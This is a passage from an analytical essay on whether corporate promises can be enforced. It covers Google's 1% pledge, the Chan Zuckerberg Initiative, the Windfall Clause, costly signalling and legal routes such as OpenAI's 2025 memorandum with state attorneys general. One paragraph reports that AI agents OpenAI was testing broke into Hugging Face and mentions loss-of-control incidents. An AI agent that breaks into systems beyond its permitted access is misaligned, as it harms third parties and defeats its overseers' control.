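Some companies withdrew from all or part of the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation as it gained legal weight. Twitter, now X, left in 2023. In January 2025 Google told the European Commission that it would drop the fact-checking commitments before the code became part of the Digital Services Act. X was still subject to the act after leaving the code, and in December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million, partly for failings in its ad archive. Platforms had first offered such archives voluntarily, for political ads, in 2018.

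California also revived the idea behind Do Not Track. Rules under the state's privacy law require companies to treat a newer browser signal, the Global Privacy Control, as a user's refusal to have their data sold. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state accused it of ignoring that signal, among other things.

Legislators can copy the text of a voluntary code and see where its wording fails. Companies that help write the code get an early say in what the law will contain. The public benefits most if officials treat the code as a trial with an end date and collect comparable figures from the start. The EU did not collect such figures until 2022.

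### Google's 1%

In their 2004 *Founders' IPO Letter*, Google's founders said they intended to give "approximately 1% of Google's equity and profits in some form" to philanthropy. They hoped the resulting institution might one day have more impact on the world than Google itself.

A year later, Sandberg (2005) explained in *About Google.org* that the company would donate or invest 3 million shares over up to 20 years, plus 1% of each year's profit. It put $90 million into a foundation and committed up to $175 million over three years to Google.org, a wider effort inside the company that could also invest in businesses. The shares were worth more than $900 million at the time, according to a newspaper report reposted by NextBillion (2005), but there was no fixed schedule. The average American company also gave away about 1% of its profit, according to the same report, so only the shares made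 Google's promise unusual.

Twenty years have now passed. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported profits of about $540 billion for 2004 to 2024, and 1% of that is $5.4 billion. After stock splits, the 3 million shares would have become 120 million. Their value depends entirely on when Google gave them, as this rough calculation from past share prices shows:

| When Google gives the shares | Value of the shares | With 1% of profits |
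|---|---|---|
| All in October 2005 | $0.9 billion | $6.3 billion |
| In equal installments over 20 years | about $7 billion | about $12 billion |
| All in October 2025 | about $30 billion | about $35 billion |

Google.org's *Impact Report* (2025) puts total funding since 2004 at nearly $6 billion, including gifts from Google's employees. That is about enough to cover the 1% of profits, with very little left for the shares. The report also counts $18 billion in donated products, which brings the total to $24 billion. That would satisfy the promise under the first two rows of the table but not the third.

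Google has counted free advertising toward its giving goal. In 2009 it gave $170 million in charitable gifts, other donations in kind and free advertising, and a Google.org director told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that this "meets our 1 percent, 1 percent goal". The founders had written "in some form" when they set the goal, so the claim is defensible. But free advertising, like Anthropic's discounts on Claude, can cost the giver far less than its stated value, and recipients can't use it to buy other things they need, such as vaccines.

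Even the cash figure is hard to check. In 2024 Google reported the same total, nearly $6 billion, for the previous ten years alone. Both statements can be true only if Google gave so little in the first decade that including it does not change the rounded total. Google.org had made only about $100 million in grants and investments by 2010, and because it was a unit of the company, it did not have to publish its spending.

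Google.org's purposes also changed. It began with global poverty, public health and climate change. In January 2008 it announced five initiatives that were supposed to guide it for five to ten years, but it dropped support for entrepreneurs in poor countries by the end of that year. In 2009 it moved away from grants and toward products that Google's engineers could build. In 2024 it put AI at the center of its giving. Its head, Maggie Johnson, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Two Decades In, Google.org Reimagines Its Role in the A.I. Era* (2024) that the aim was to "align it with what's important for the company."

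Nobody outside Google had a right to object to these changes, though some may have been wise, since the company's engineers probably know more about software than about rural poverty. Google also never transferred the 3 million shares to a separate owner. It promised to spend their value over time, so the amount set aside for the public did not automatically rise with the share price.

### The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative

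In December 2015 Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised to give away 99% of their Facebook shares, then worth about $45 billion, during their lifetimes. The promise came from a founder rather than a company, but it is the largest pledge of technology shares on record that is old enough to judge.

The couple set up the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI) as a limited liability company, a form Anthropic has since chosen for its fund. According to Facebook's filing at the time, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Mark Zuckerberg to Give His Fortune Away Without Punishing Shareholders* (2015), Zuckerberg would control the voting and sale of any shares CZI held. He planned to sell or give away no more than $1 billion of shares a year for the first three years. The money could go to philanthropy, "public advocacy, and other activities for the public good".

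Zuckerberg gave a reasonable explanation for this choice in The Independent's *Zuckerberg explains why he is not giving 99% of his Facebook shares*, saying that transferring shares to the company brought no tax benefit but gave the couple more flexibility. Unlike CZI, an American private foundation generally has to pay out about 5% of its assets each year and publish its tax return.

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI) reports about $7.22 billion in grants since 2015 and nearly $300 million in investments. The grants equal 16% of what the shares were worth at the time of the promise, but less than 4% of Zuckerberg's fortune, which has since passed $200 billion (Witman, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg’s fortune tops $200 billion*). The grants figure may leave out some of CZI's spending on its own laboratories and computers.

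Zuckerberg has not broken the promise, because the couple have until the end of their lives to keep it, and he is 42. The science organization that now receives most of the money has a budget of about $1 billion a year. At that rate, giving away $200 billion would take 200 years, and the fortune would grow if it earned more than 0.5% a year. To keep the promise, the couple will have to give much faster in later decades, as Bill Gates is doing with a foundation that plans to spend roughly $200 billion by 2045.

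The shares still give Zuckerberg control of Meta. In October 2026, according to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), holding companies with the couple's names or CZI's initials held 56.1% of the votes and used them to approve a new class of non-voting shares. Zuckerberg could sell these shares to pay a proposed California tax on billionaires. In principle, he could also give them away without losing control, which makes the pledge easier to keep.

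The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI) changed its causes even more than Google did. It initially worked on science, education, housing, immigration and criminal justice. In 2025 it ended its grants for diversity and immigration advocacy, and in November Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg announced that Biohub, their network of biology laboratories, would get the vast majority of their resources. CZI then cut about 70 jobs, or 8% of its staff (Lake, 2026, *The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative cut 70 jobs*).

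Fortune (2025) saw a "strategic alignment" between Zuckerberg and Chan's philanthropic shift toward science and Zuckerberg's move toward the Trump administration. The couple told Ortutay (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Priscilla Chan shift philanthropy focus*, that they had been moving toward science for years before the 2024 election. They had given $4 billion to basic science since 2016, which partly supports their account. Biology may also be a better use of the money. But a housing charity that had planned around the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's support had no special claim to it.

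### What the kept promise had that the others lacked

Of the promises in this section, only Comcast's was backed by a regulator's order that set a price, who qualified for it and for how long. Precision alone would not have been enough, since Google named an exact number of shares but could choose when to pay, and the advertisers named a deadline but could argue about what "track" meant.

Comcast also had more to gain than Facebook from keeping its promise. Its cables already ran past most of the homes the promise covered, so adding a customer at $9.95 a month cost it little, and it soon wanted regulators to approve another merger. Facebook had already completed its purchase of WhatsApp when WhatsApp changed its terms, so regulators had little left to withhold.

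Frontier developers seldom need approval for a merger, but they repeatedly ask governments for other things, such as contracts, data center permits and power grid connections. To hold an AI company to a promise, officials could write it into one of those agreements, with a deadline before the company's next request.

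## What the promise costs the company, and when

Comcast's broadband promise was easy to believe because it cost the company little to keep. An AI company's promise to share its future wealth costs little to make but could cost a fortune to keep, and the cost test is meant to expose that difference.

### When a promise carries information

Suppose a $100 million gift to charity would win an AI company $60 million worth of goodwill from customers, staff and officials. A company that cares only about profit would lose $40 million on the gift, so it wouldn't give. A company that also values the good the money does at $50 million would come out $10 million ahead, so it would. Anyone who sees the gift can therefore infer that the company cares about something besides profit. If the goodwill were worth $150 million, both companies would give. The charity would still receive $100 million, but observers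 could no longer infer anything about the company's motives from the gift.

Economists call the first kind of gift a costly signal. It carries information only because a company that didn't mean it would find it too expensive. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses "fakeability" for the same concern, that a company might send a signal without doing what the signal stands for. A bare promise to give $100 million in ten years is very easy to fake, because it costs neither company anything today.

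National leaders have a similar problem when they want other countries to believe a threat. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two solutions. A leader can sink costs, for example by mobilizing troops, which costs money whatever happens next, or tie hands, by making a public commitment that would anger voters if the leader backed down. A leader who ties hands and follows through loses nothing extra, and in Fearon's model leaders do better on average by tying hands.

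A company sinks costs when it pays cash, and ties its hands when it signs a contract with heavy damages for breach. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applies the same distinction to safety pledges, classing public commitments to test AI models as tying hands and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. The money for a testing facility is spent whether or not anyone is watching, but a commitment to test ties a company's hands only if someone would notice a missed test and penalize the company.

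*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) added two more kinds of cost. The sender incurs installment costs over time, and may stop. The sender incurs reducible costs at once but can recover them by following through. In Quek's experiments, 1,707 American adults read about a country threatening war over territory and judged whether it would carry out the threat. For three of the four kinds of cost, only a large cost made the threat more believable than no cost did. Reducible costs made it more believable even when they were small.

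A company could copy this by leaving a deposit with an independent trustee. The trustee would count the deposit toward the promised sum if the company paid, and keep it if the company defaulted. But the experiments measured what onlookers believed about a war, so they are only weak evidence of how people would judge a company.

### The Windfall Clause

The best-developed proposal for sharing AI profits is the Windfall Clause. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested it, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's *windfall clause* page, and *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) worked it out in detail. A company that signs would bind itself to donate part of its profits if advanced AI ever made it richer than any company in history. The paper's rough threshold is a yearly pre-tax profit of 1% of world output, or more than $1 trillion today.

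They offer these rates as an illustration:

| Slice of yearly profits, measured against world output | Share of that slice the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits within its slice. Suppose a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, about $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion, and $464 billion on the rest. The total is $488 billion, or nearly 10% of its profits.

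O'Keefe and colleagues found no company that had reached the 20% slice. They included the 1% slice partly so that a company would get used to paying and would find it harder to argue later that it had never meant to be bound.

O'Keefe and colleagues expect a company that signs the Clause to gain goodwill and recruit more easily. They also list a lower risk of hostile regulation, heavy taxes and expropriation, so heading off government action is part of their case for signing. They don't intend the Clause to replace taxes, and they support public solutions too.

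One precedent for such promises shows the political motive clearly. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalization, it offered the colonial government a large check for social welfare. The governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

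### Cheap to sign, expensive to keep

Suppose a company that signs the promise has a 2% chance of owing $500 billion in 20 years. Money invested at 10% a year grows about 6.7-fold in that time, so a certain debt of $500 billion would cost about $74 billion today. The expected cost at signing is 2% of that, or about $1.5 billion, but the company must pay the full $500 billion if the debt comes due.

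The cost doesn't wait until the last day to rise. It climbs as the date gets closer and the windfall gets more likely, as in this hypothetical path:

| Years until payment | Chance that the company will owe it | Expected cost at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | $1.5 billion |
| 10 | 20% | $39 billion |
| 2 | 80% | $331 billion |
| 0 | 100% | $500 billion |

A short conference version of the proposal, by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), made a similar estimate for a company with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060. They put the cost at $649 million, only 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015, Gilead Sciences, gave in cash that year. (They took 10% off the sum for each year of waiting. The more usual method, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives about $1.1 billion.)

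The low cost also matters legally, because directors must act in their company's interest and American courts judge a decision by its expected cost when the directors made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the Clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion, which would be excessive pay for running a company that investors had valued at $100 million earlier that year, but they were reasonable pay when Facebook granted them.

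The promise costs little today, which attracts companies but also gives reason to doubt that they will pay. Suppose breaking it would cost a company $50 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. A company that plans to default faces a 2% chance of losing that amount in 20 years, which costs it about $150 million today. A company that plans to pay faces a cost ten times as large, about $1.5 billion. If signing brings goodwill worth $1 billion, the company that plans to default gains $850 million, while the one that plans to pay loses about $500 million unless it cares about the good the money would do. The Clause could therefore attract less trustworthy companies, as TRUSTe's privacy seal did.

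O'Keefe and colleagues call signing a "convincing, costly signal", which is hard to reconcile with their argument that it costs so little. They point out that directors should become less willing to sign as a windfall becomes more likely. By that logic, a signature is mild evidence that the company doesn't expect to owe anything soon.

A promise to pay a large sum can be credible even if it costs little to make. Insurers make such promises every day, and people believe them because regulators require insurers to hold reserves and courts make them pay claims. The Clause would need similar enforcement, with a penalty for default of more than $500 billion. It is unclear whether anyone could impose that penalty on one of the richest companies in history.

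*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives two reasons why such penalties tend to fail. The paper is about how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, but both reasons apply to companies too. One is a "power shift", the familiar commitment problem in which whoever made the promise becomes too powerful for the penalty to deter them. The other is a "type shift", in which the people in charge, or their aims, change. The executives who sign a Windfall Clause may be sincere and still have no say over the payment 20 years later.

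### Would companies want to stay in?

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) are more optimistic in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. They add the Clause to an existing model of a race to build transformative AI. Each company chooses how careful to be, and being careful slows it down. The fastest company wins, but if it has been careless there may be a disaster that leaves every company with nothing. The worse the companies think it would be for a rival to win, the less careful they are.

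The Clause makes losing less painful, because the winner has to give part of the prize to causes that the losers also value. The companies then have less reason to race. In one example that follows the paper's equations, two companies each think a rival's victory would be half as bad as a disaster, and value a donated prize at 80% of one they keep. The leader's expected payoff, as a share of the whole prize, depends on how far ahead it is:

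| Share of the prize that the winner donates | Leader slightly ahead | Leader far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40, with a 60% chance of disaster | 1.00, with no risk of disaster |
| 65% | 0.87, with no risk of disaster | 0.87, with no risk of disaster |
| All of it | 0.80, with no risk of disaster | 0.80, with no risk of disaster |

In a close race, even the leader doubles its expected payoff by agreeing to donate everything, compared with having no Clause, because it no longer has to take safety risks to stay ahead. It would rather donate only 65%, which is just enough to remove the danger, so it will want to renegotiate.

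Bova and colleagues find that companies have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous, for instance because it has more competitors. They also conclude that companies would rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead, since agreeing on a Clause is usually easier at that stage than before.

That conclusion is too reassuring about a company with a big lead. Such a company can be careful even without the Clause, so the Clause takes its money without making it any safer. The paper acknowledges that this leader is no better off, but doesn't report how often a company leads by that much. In its standard example of two companies with randomly drawn abilities, its equations imply that the leader is that far ahead 56% of the time. In those cases, the company most likely to owe the money also has the most to gain from leaving.

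The model also assumes that the winner pays. Bova and colleagues call doubts about this the largest concern for the Clause's credibility, but argue that companies gain so much from the Clause that they have a strong incentive to find a way to bind themselves. That is a good reason to want a binding Clause before the race ends, but it doesn't give the winner a reason to pay afterwards. Other generous assumptions are that the Clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, that the race has a single winner, and that a disaster hurts all the companies equally.

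### Who would control the money?

The blogger Larks argued in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (2023) that the Clause could make companies race harder. Suppose a chief executive owns 10% of a company that makes $1 trillion in profit. Without the Clause, the executive's share is $100 billion. If the company has to donate half its profits, that share falls to $50 billion, but the executive might also get to decide how to give away $500 billion.

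Executives can't spend that money on themselves. But many technology executives have strong political interests, and for them a vast charitable budget may be nearly as good as personal wealth. Winning would become more attractive, and losing would be worse, because a rival could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on causes the loser opposes. This reverses the effect in the model, where the losers prefer the winner's donations to its profits.

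In the comments, one reader replied that the original proposal sends the money to a trust outside the company's control, so the chief executive wouldn't spend it. Larks answered that no company was known to have set up a legally binding trust of this kind, and that managers would have a lot of say in its design. The proposal suggests giving companies "some influence" over the spending to persuade them to sign.

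Larks's solution is to name the beneficiaries in advance, for example by promising everyone an equal cash payment. If every company named the same beneficiaries, an executive would have much less reason to care which company won. Defaults would also be easier to spot, since people promised a specific payment would know if it didn't arrive.

### Ranking promises by what they cost now

Headline figures are a poor guide to cost, because a company can promise $500 billion more cheaply than it can hand over $2 billion. It is more useful to ask how much the company has given up today for each $100 it promises:

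| Promise | Given up today for each $100 promised | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Cash paid | $100 | Nothing, because the money has gone |
| Shares irrevocably transferred | $100 at today's price | Affect the value of the shares by how it runs the business |
| Shares set aside | Little or nothing while the company controls them | Delay, change the purpose or take the shares back |
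| Profits above a threshold | About 30 cents in the $500 billion example | Refuse to pay, or try to move the profits elsewhere |
| Statement of intent | Nothing | Almost anything |

Google's 3 million shares belong in the third row because the company never gave them to a separate owner. The Giving Pledge, a nonbinding promise by billionaires to donate more than half their wealth, belongs in the last row. A promise can also move up the table as the company gives shares away. If it gives away a tenth of its set-aside shares each year, a tenth of the promise is certain after one year.

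The ranking measures how much a reader has to take on trust, not how much the public can expect to receive. A Clause that costs an honest company $1.5 billion today is worth more than a $100 million gift if the chance that the company would pay is above about 7%, so a legislator who accepts only cash might turn down the better offer.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a way to make the Clause firmer without making it more expensive. The company could immediately give a nonprofit bonds that convert into shares only if the windfall arrives. The nonprofit would then already own a claim, instead of having to ask for money once the company was enormously powerful.

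A legislator could also offer the company a choice between signing the Clause and paying its expected cost, $1.5 billion, into an independent fund now. A company that plans to keep its promise should find the two about equally expensive. One that plans to default will much prefer to sign, because signing costs it only $150 million. Choosing to sign wouldn't prove bad faith, since an honest company might be short of cash or think a windfall much less likely than 2%. But the company would have to say which reason applied, and if it tells investors to expect enormous profits, it would have trouble claiming that a windfall is so unlikely.

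## Who could enforce the promise

A legislator who accepts a signature on the Windfall Clause instead of money now is relying on someone to collect the money later. The enforcement test therefore covers who has standing (the legal right to sue), what a court would order if the plaintiff won, and who can change the terms in the meantime.

A promise can fail if nobody else has standing to enforce it. When Google.org changed its causes, nobody outside Google had standing to object. A promise can also fail if the penalty for breaking it is too small. The European Commission fined Facebook over WhatsApp, but the fine was tiny compared with the price of the deal. Finally, a promise can fail if the party that made it can change it, as Chad's parliament could with Chad's promise to the World Bank.

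A company can put a promise into at least seven legal forms, which run roughly from weakest to strongest below.

### Blog posts and press statements

A promise on a company's website usually isn't a contract, because nobody gave the company anything in return for it. But American consumer law forbids businesses to deceive their customers, including in what they publish. The FTC enforces the federal rule, and state attorneys general enforce state versions. In general, a statement breaks these rules if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that would affect what they buy.

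These rules work much better on claims about the present than on promises about the future. If a company says it tests every model before release and it doesn't, the statement is false on the day it appears. The FTC brought this kind of case against TRUSTe over skipped annual checks. If a company says it will give away 5% of its shares and later changes its mind, the statement was deceptive only if the company never meant it, which is hard to prove. The gift also has little to do with whether a chatbot is worth its price.

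Companies can still be sued over statements about their ethics. In 1998 a California activist, Marc Kasky, sued Nike over its public claims about conditions in the factories that made its shoes. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that such claims could be commercial speech, which the First Amendment protects less strongly, and Nike later settled for $1.5 million. In 2004 California's voters limited private suits under the law Kasky used to people who had lost money or property, so most cases like his now depend on a public prosecutor.

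Two state attorneys general sued OpenAI in 2026, partly over what it had told the public. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. Its suit, filed on June 1, has ten counts, including fraudulent misrepresentation, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026) notes that the complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's page on parental controls.

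California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, after AI agents the company was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

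The suit relies only partly on OpenAI's published promises. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI repeatedly gave the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, and that it broke its own internal policies. The state treats the assurances as false claims about what OpenAI was already doing, and isn't asking the court to enforce them as promises. A public nuisance claim depends on the danger to the public, so California could have brought that part of the suit even if OpenAI had promised nothing.

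If California wins, the court could order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to pay penalties. The California Department of Justice's *People v. Hyundai*, from an unrelated case, describes these penalties as mandatory for each act of unfair competition. The maximum is $2,500 per violation, so the total depends heavily on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI would owe at most $200,000 if the court counted 80 loss-of-control incidents, but could owe $25 billion if it counted 10 million misled users. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh. Penalties like these go to the government, not to the people who expected the company to keep its word.

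A company can also edit the promises on its website whenever it likes. A lawsuit can address what the page said before the edit, but it can't force the company to keep making the same promise.

### Statements to investors

Before selling shares to the public, a company must file a detailed account of its business with the Securities and Exchange Commission. People who buy those shares can sue over a false statement of an important fact in the filing, usually without proving that the company meant to mislead them. They generally have to prove intent or recklessness if they sue over later statements.

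Securities law is a poor way to enforce a benefit-sharing pledge because investors can recover only what they lost. If a company worth $1 trillion told investors it would give away 5% of its shares and then didn't, its shareholders would be about $50 billion better off than if it had kept the promise, so they would have no loss to sue over.

Safety pledges are different, because an accident could make a company's share price collapse. Cooley's *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026) notes that large frontier developers must now by law send their directors quarterly summaries of employees' anonymous reports of catastrophic risk. If a company's public filings sounded much calmer than those summaries, investors could use the difference as evidence that it knew its statements were false. That threat gives directors a reason to describe the risks honestly, although they could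 also avoid it by promising less.

### Pledges to a charity

American courts don't normally enforce a promise to make a gift, but a charity can often get around this by showing that it relied on the promise, for instance by starting work on a building. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, says a charitable pledge can bind the donor even without proof of reliance, if enforcing the pledge is the only way to avoid injustice.

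Iowa's Supreme Court adopted this rule in 1974, in a case against Northwestern Bell, a telephone company that had written to a new college promising $15,000 over three years. The college failed, but the court enforced the pledge. In 1989 the highest court in Massachusetts refused to enforce a dying man's spoken promise of $25,000 to his synagogue, even though the congregation had included the money in its budget. Few states have adopted the Restatement's rule outright, so whether a promise can be enforced depends heavily on which state's law applies.

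Under either approach, the pledge needs a recipient. If a company promises money "to the public", no charity has a claim, and a fund that the company owns is unlikely to sue its owner. A company that wanted to be bound could make the pledge in writing to a named, independent charity, state the amount and date, choose the law of a state like Iowa to govern it, and invite the charity to make plans that rely on the money. The company would then usually need the charity's consent to change the terms.

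### Contracts, and why breaking one could pay

In a contract, each side gives something in return for the other's promise. Two parties can also make a contract to benefit a third. The third party can sue if the other two clearly intended to give it that right, but courts seldom extend the right to the whole public. A particular trust named in the contract has a claim, while probably nobody could sue over a promise to benefit "humanity". Unless the contract says otherwise, the original parties can usually change it until the beneficiary accepts it, relies on it or sues.

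The Windfall Clause would be a contract between a developer and whoever is to receive its profits. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, part of an unfinished series on whether courts could enforce the Clause, considers nine possible legal problems. It concludes that directors would not breach their duties by signing, and that a little careful drafting would deal with several of the other problems. The only problem it rates as both definitely real and definitely not easy to fix is that the recipient would have no valuable remedy if the developer broke the contract.

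English courts usually award money for a broken contract. When a loss depends on future events, they estimate the chances but ignore anything they consider remote speculation. American courts similarly require the loss to be proved with reasonable certainty.

Suppose a company might owe $500 billion in ten years, and knows that the chance of owing it has risen to 20%. As in the earlier example, that liability is worth about $39 billion in today's money. If the company breaks the contract now and the judge puts the chance at 2%, it will owe only $3.9 billion in damages, or nothing if the judge considers the payment too speculative. To prove the real odds, the recipient would need technical evidence that is under the company's control.

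Once the profits have arrived, they are no longer speculative, and the recipient's case becomes much easier. But the company may still prefer to fight. If it owes $500 billion, has a 60% chance of losing in court and would spend $2 billion on lawyers, refusing to pay would cost it an expected $302 billion. Lawyers call this efficient breach. The calculation excludes the reaction of angry customers and governments, which might cost the company far more than the lawsuit.

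The recipient could instead ask for specific performance, a court order to do what the contract says. Courts can refuse, and often do when compensation would be an adequate substitute, as it may well seem to be when the promise was to pay money. English courts also won't grant the order to somebody who gave nothing in return for the promise, even if the company made the promise legally binding by signing a formal deed.

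A developer can also move assets before the payment falls due. Suppose its main shareholders realize before anyone else that one of its units is about to make a fortune. They have the developer sell the unit to a second company, which never signed the Clause, in exchange for shares in the buyer. The developer then distributes those shares to its shareholders. The shareholders still own the windfall, but the developer's profits never reach the threshold. To undo the sale, the intended recipient of the payment would have to prove what the unit was worth and that the buyer had acted in bad faith.

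#### Possible repairs

The contract could let a panel of experts, rather than a judge, set any damages. But the company would push for skeptical experts and would know more than any of them about its own prospects. If the experts put the chance at 10% when it was 20%, the company would still save about $19 billion by breaking the contract.

The parties could also agree in writing that a windfall is a realistic possibility, so that the company couldn't later call it speculation. But English courts strike out penalties that are out of all proportion to the interest they protect, so a judge might strike out billions of dollars in damages for profits that never appeared.

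Another fix addresses asset transfers. *England & Wales & Windfalls* suggests requiring the developer to warn the recipient of the promised benefits before transferring its technology to anyone else, so that the recipient has time to ask a court to stop the deal. This fails if the company breaks that term too, since it can transfer software in an instant. A general duty to act in good faith would cover ways of evading the promise that nobody foresaw. American law implies such a duty in contracts, but English courts have been hostile to it even when a contract states it explicitly.

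Transferring shares early works much better, because the recipient no longer has to sue for them. It also defeats the scheme above. If a charity already owns 10% of the developer, it gets 10% of the second company's shares when the developer distributes them to its shareholders. Insiders could still cheat the charity by buying the unit at a low price or issuing themselves cheap new shares. But the charity could sue as a shareholder, and courts have long experience with such cases.

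A contract to transfer shares later is weaker. English courts are fairly willing to order the delivery of shares in a private company, because the recipient can't get them anywhere else. Anyone can buy a listed company's shares, so after an IPO a court is more likely to award money instead. The market price would make the amount easy to work out.

An early transfer requires the company to give up shares that may still become enormously valuable. A company may have an honest reason to refuse, such as wanting to keep control, but it could address that concern by transferring non-voting shares.

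### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Their directors must weigh the interests of the people the company affects as well as those of shareholders, but Delaware law gives the people affected no right to enforce this duty. Only shareholders can sue, and those who sue must together own at least 2% of the company. If it is listed on a national exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough.

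Listing a company therefore makes it much easier for shareholders to sue. In a private company worth $1 trillion, they would need to hold $20 billion of its shares. Once the company is listed, a few charities could easily qualify by pooling their shares.

Shareholders who sued would probably lose. Courts will accept almost any balance directors choose between profit and the company's public purpose, provided the directors were well informed and had no personal stake in the decision. Even if the shareholders won, the directors would rarely owe damages. Since 2020, a company has also been able to drop its public purpose if its board and a simple majority of its voting shares approve, unless its charter requires more.

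### Charitable assets

The law protects money much better once it belongs to a charity. The San Francisco Foundation explained in a petition about OpenAI that a California charity holds all its assets for charitable purposes, and that the attorney general must make sure it uses them that way. Delaware's attorney general has a similar role. The Delaware Department of Justice wrote in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity". A public official can therefore sue on humanity's behalf to enforce a promise that would be almost impossible to enforce as a contract.

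#### The 2025 terms

OpenAI started as a nonprofit and later planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. After the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, intervened, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in charge. In October 2025 it accepted a list of terms, and in return the attorneys general didn't object to its revised plan.

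The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove the business's directors. On safety and security issues, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk rules would allow it. The company must publish a progress report at least once a year.

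The terms on standing are unusually strong. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The attorney general can also hire experts, at the nonprofit's expense, to review major changes.

The remedies are less clear. The memorandum sets no penalty for breaking its terms, so a judge would have to decide what to order. It also doesn't specify how much the nonprofit must give away, so a court couldn't enforce a particular amount.

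The agreement also allows the nonprofit to agree to a change of control or mission after giving the attorney general 21 days' notice. The attorney general can sue in that time but has no veto. The nonprofit controls the business only while it holds a special class of shares, which its own board can decide to give up. In September 2026, nearly all of that board's members also sat on the business's board.

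Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI is keeping to the terms. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, checked 20 of them that September. It rated five as met, including the committee's power to halt releases. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, had testified that the committee formally asked for a delay twice. The campaign could only presume compliance with eight more terms, because OpenAI had published too little. It rated three as potentially broken, including the duty to put the mission first on safety.

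In the opening paragraphs of California's November suit, Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators detailed information about its incidents. Those paragraphs don't mention the memorandum, although he filed the suit in the court that the memorandum names. The suit also names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant, and any penalty the foundation paid would come out of money meant for the public.

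#### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI in 2024. He argued that it held his donations in a charitable trust and had broken that trust by becoming a for-profit business. He wanted up to $150 billion returned to the nonprofit, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman removed, and the for-profit company dismantled, according to Michigan Public (2026). OpenAI's lawyer said the donations had come without conditions and that Musk therefore had no trust to enforce.

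After three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken its promise.

Musk had three years to sue, and the two sides disagreed about when that period began. According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, OpenAI pointed to the end of Musk's direct donations in 2017 and the creation of its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk said the breach wasn't complete until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023.

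Anyone trying to enforce a promise that a company abandons gradually would face the same difficulty. A donor who sues at the first small change may be told that the company hasn't broken its promise yet, but one who waits for proof may miss the deadline to sue. Donors can reduce this problem by insisting that the promise include a number and a date, as the European carmakers' promise did. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring a claim over charitable assets, but nobody can force an attorney general to sue.

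### Statutes

A law can bind a company that never promised anything. It can also turn a voluntary promise into a duty. California did this for safety pledges with SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and bars them from making misleading statements about their compliance. Only the attorney general can sue, and penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

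The company still writes the framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI said the group had misread the document but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026).

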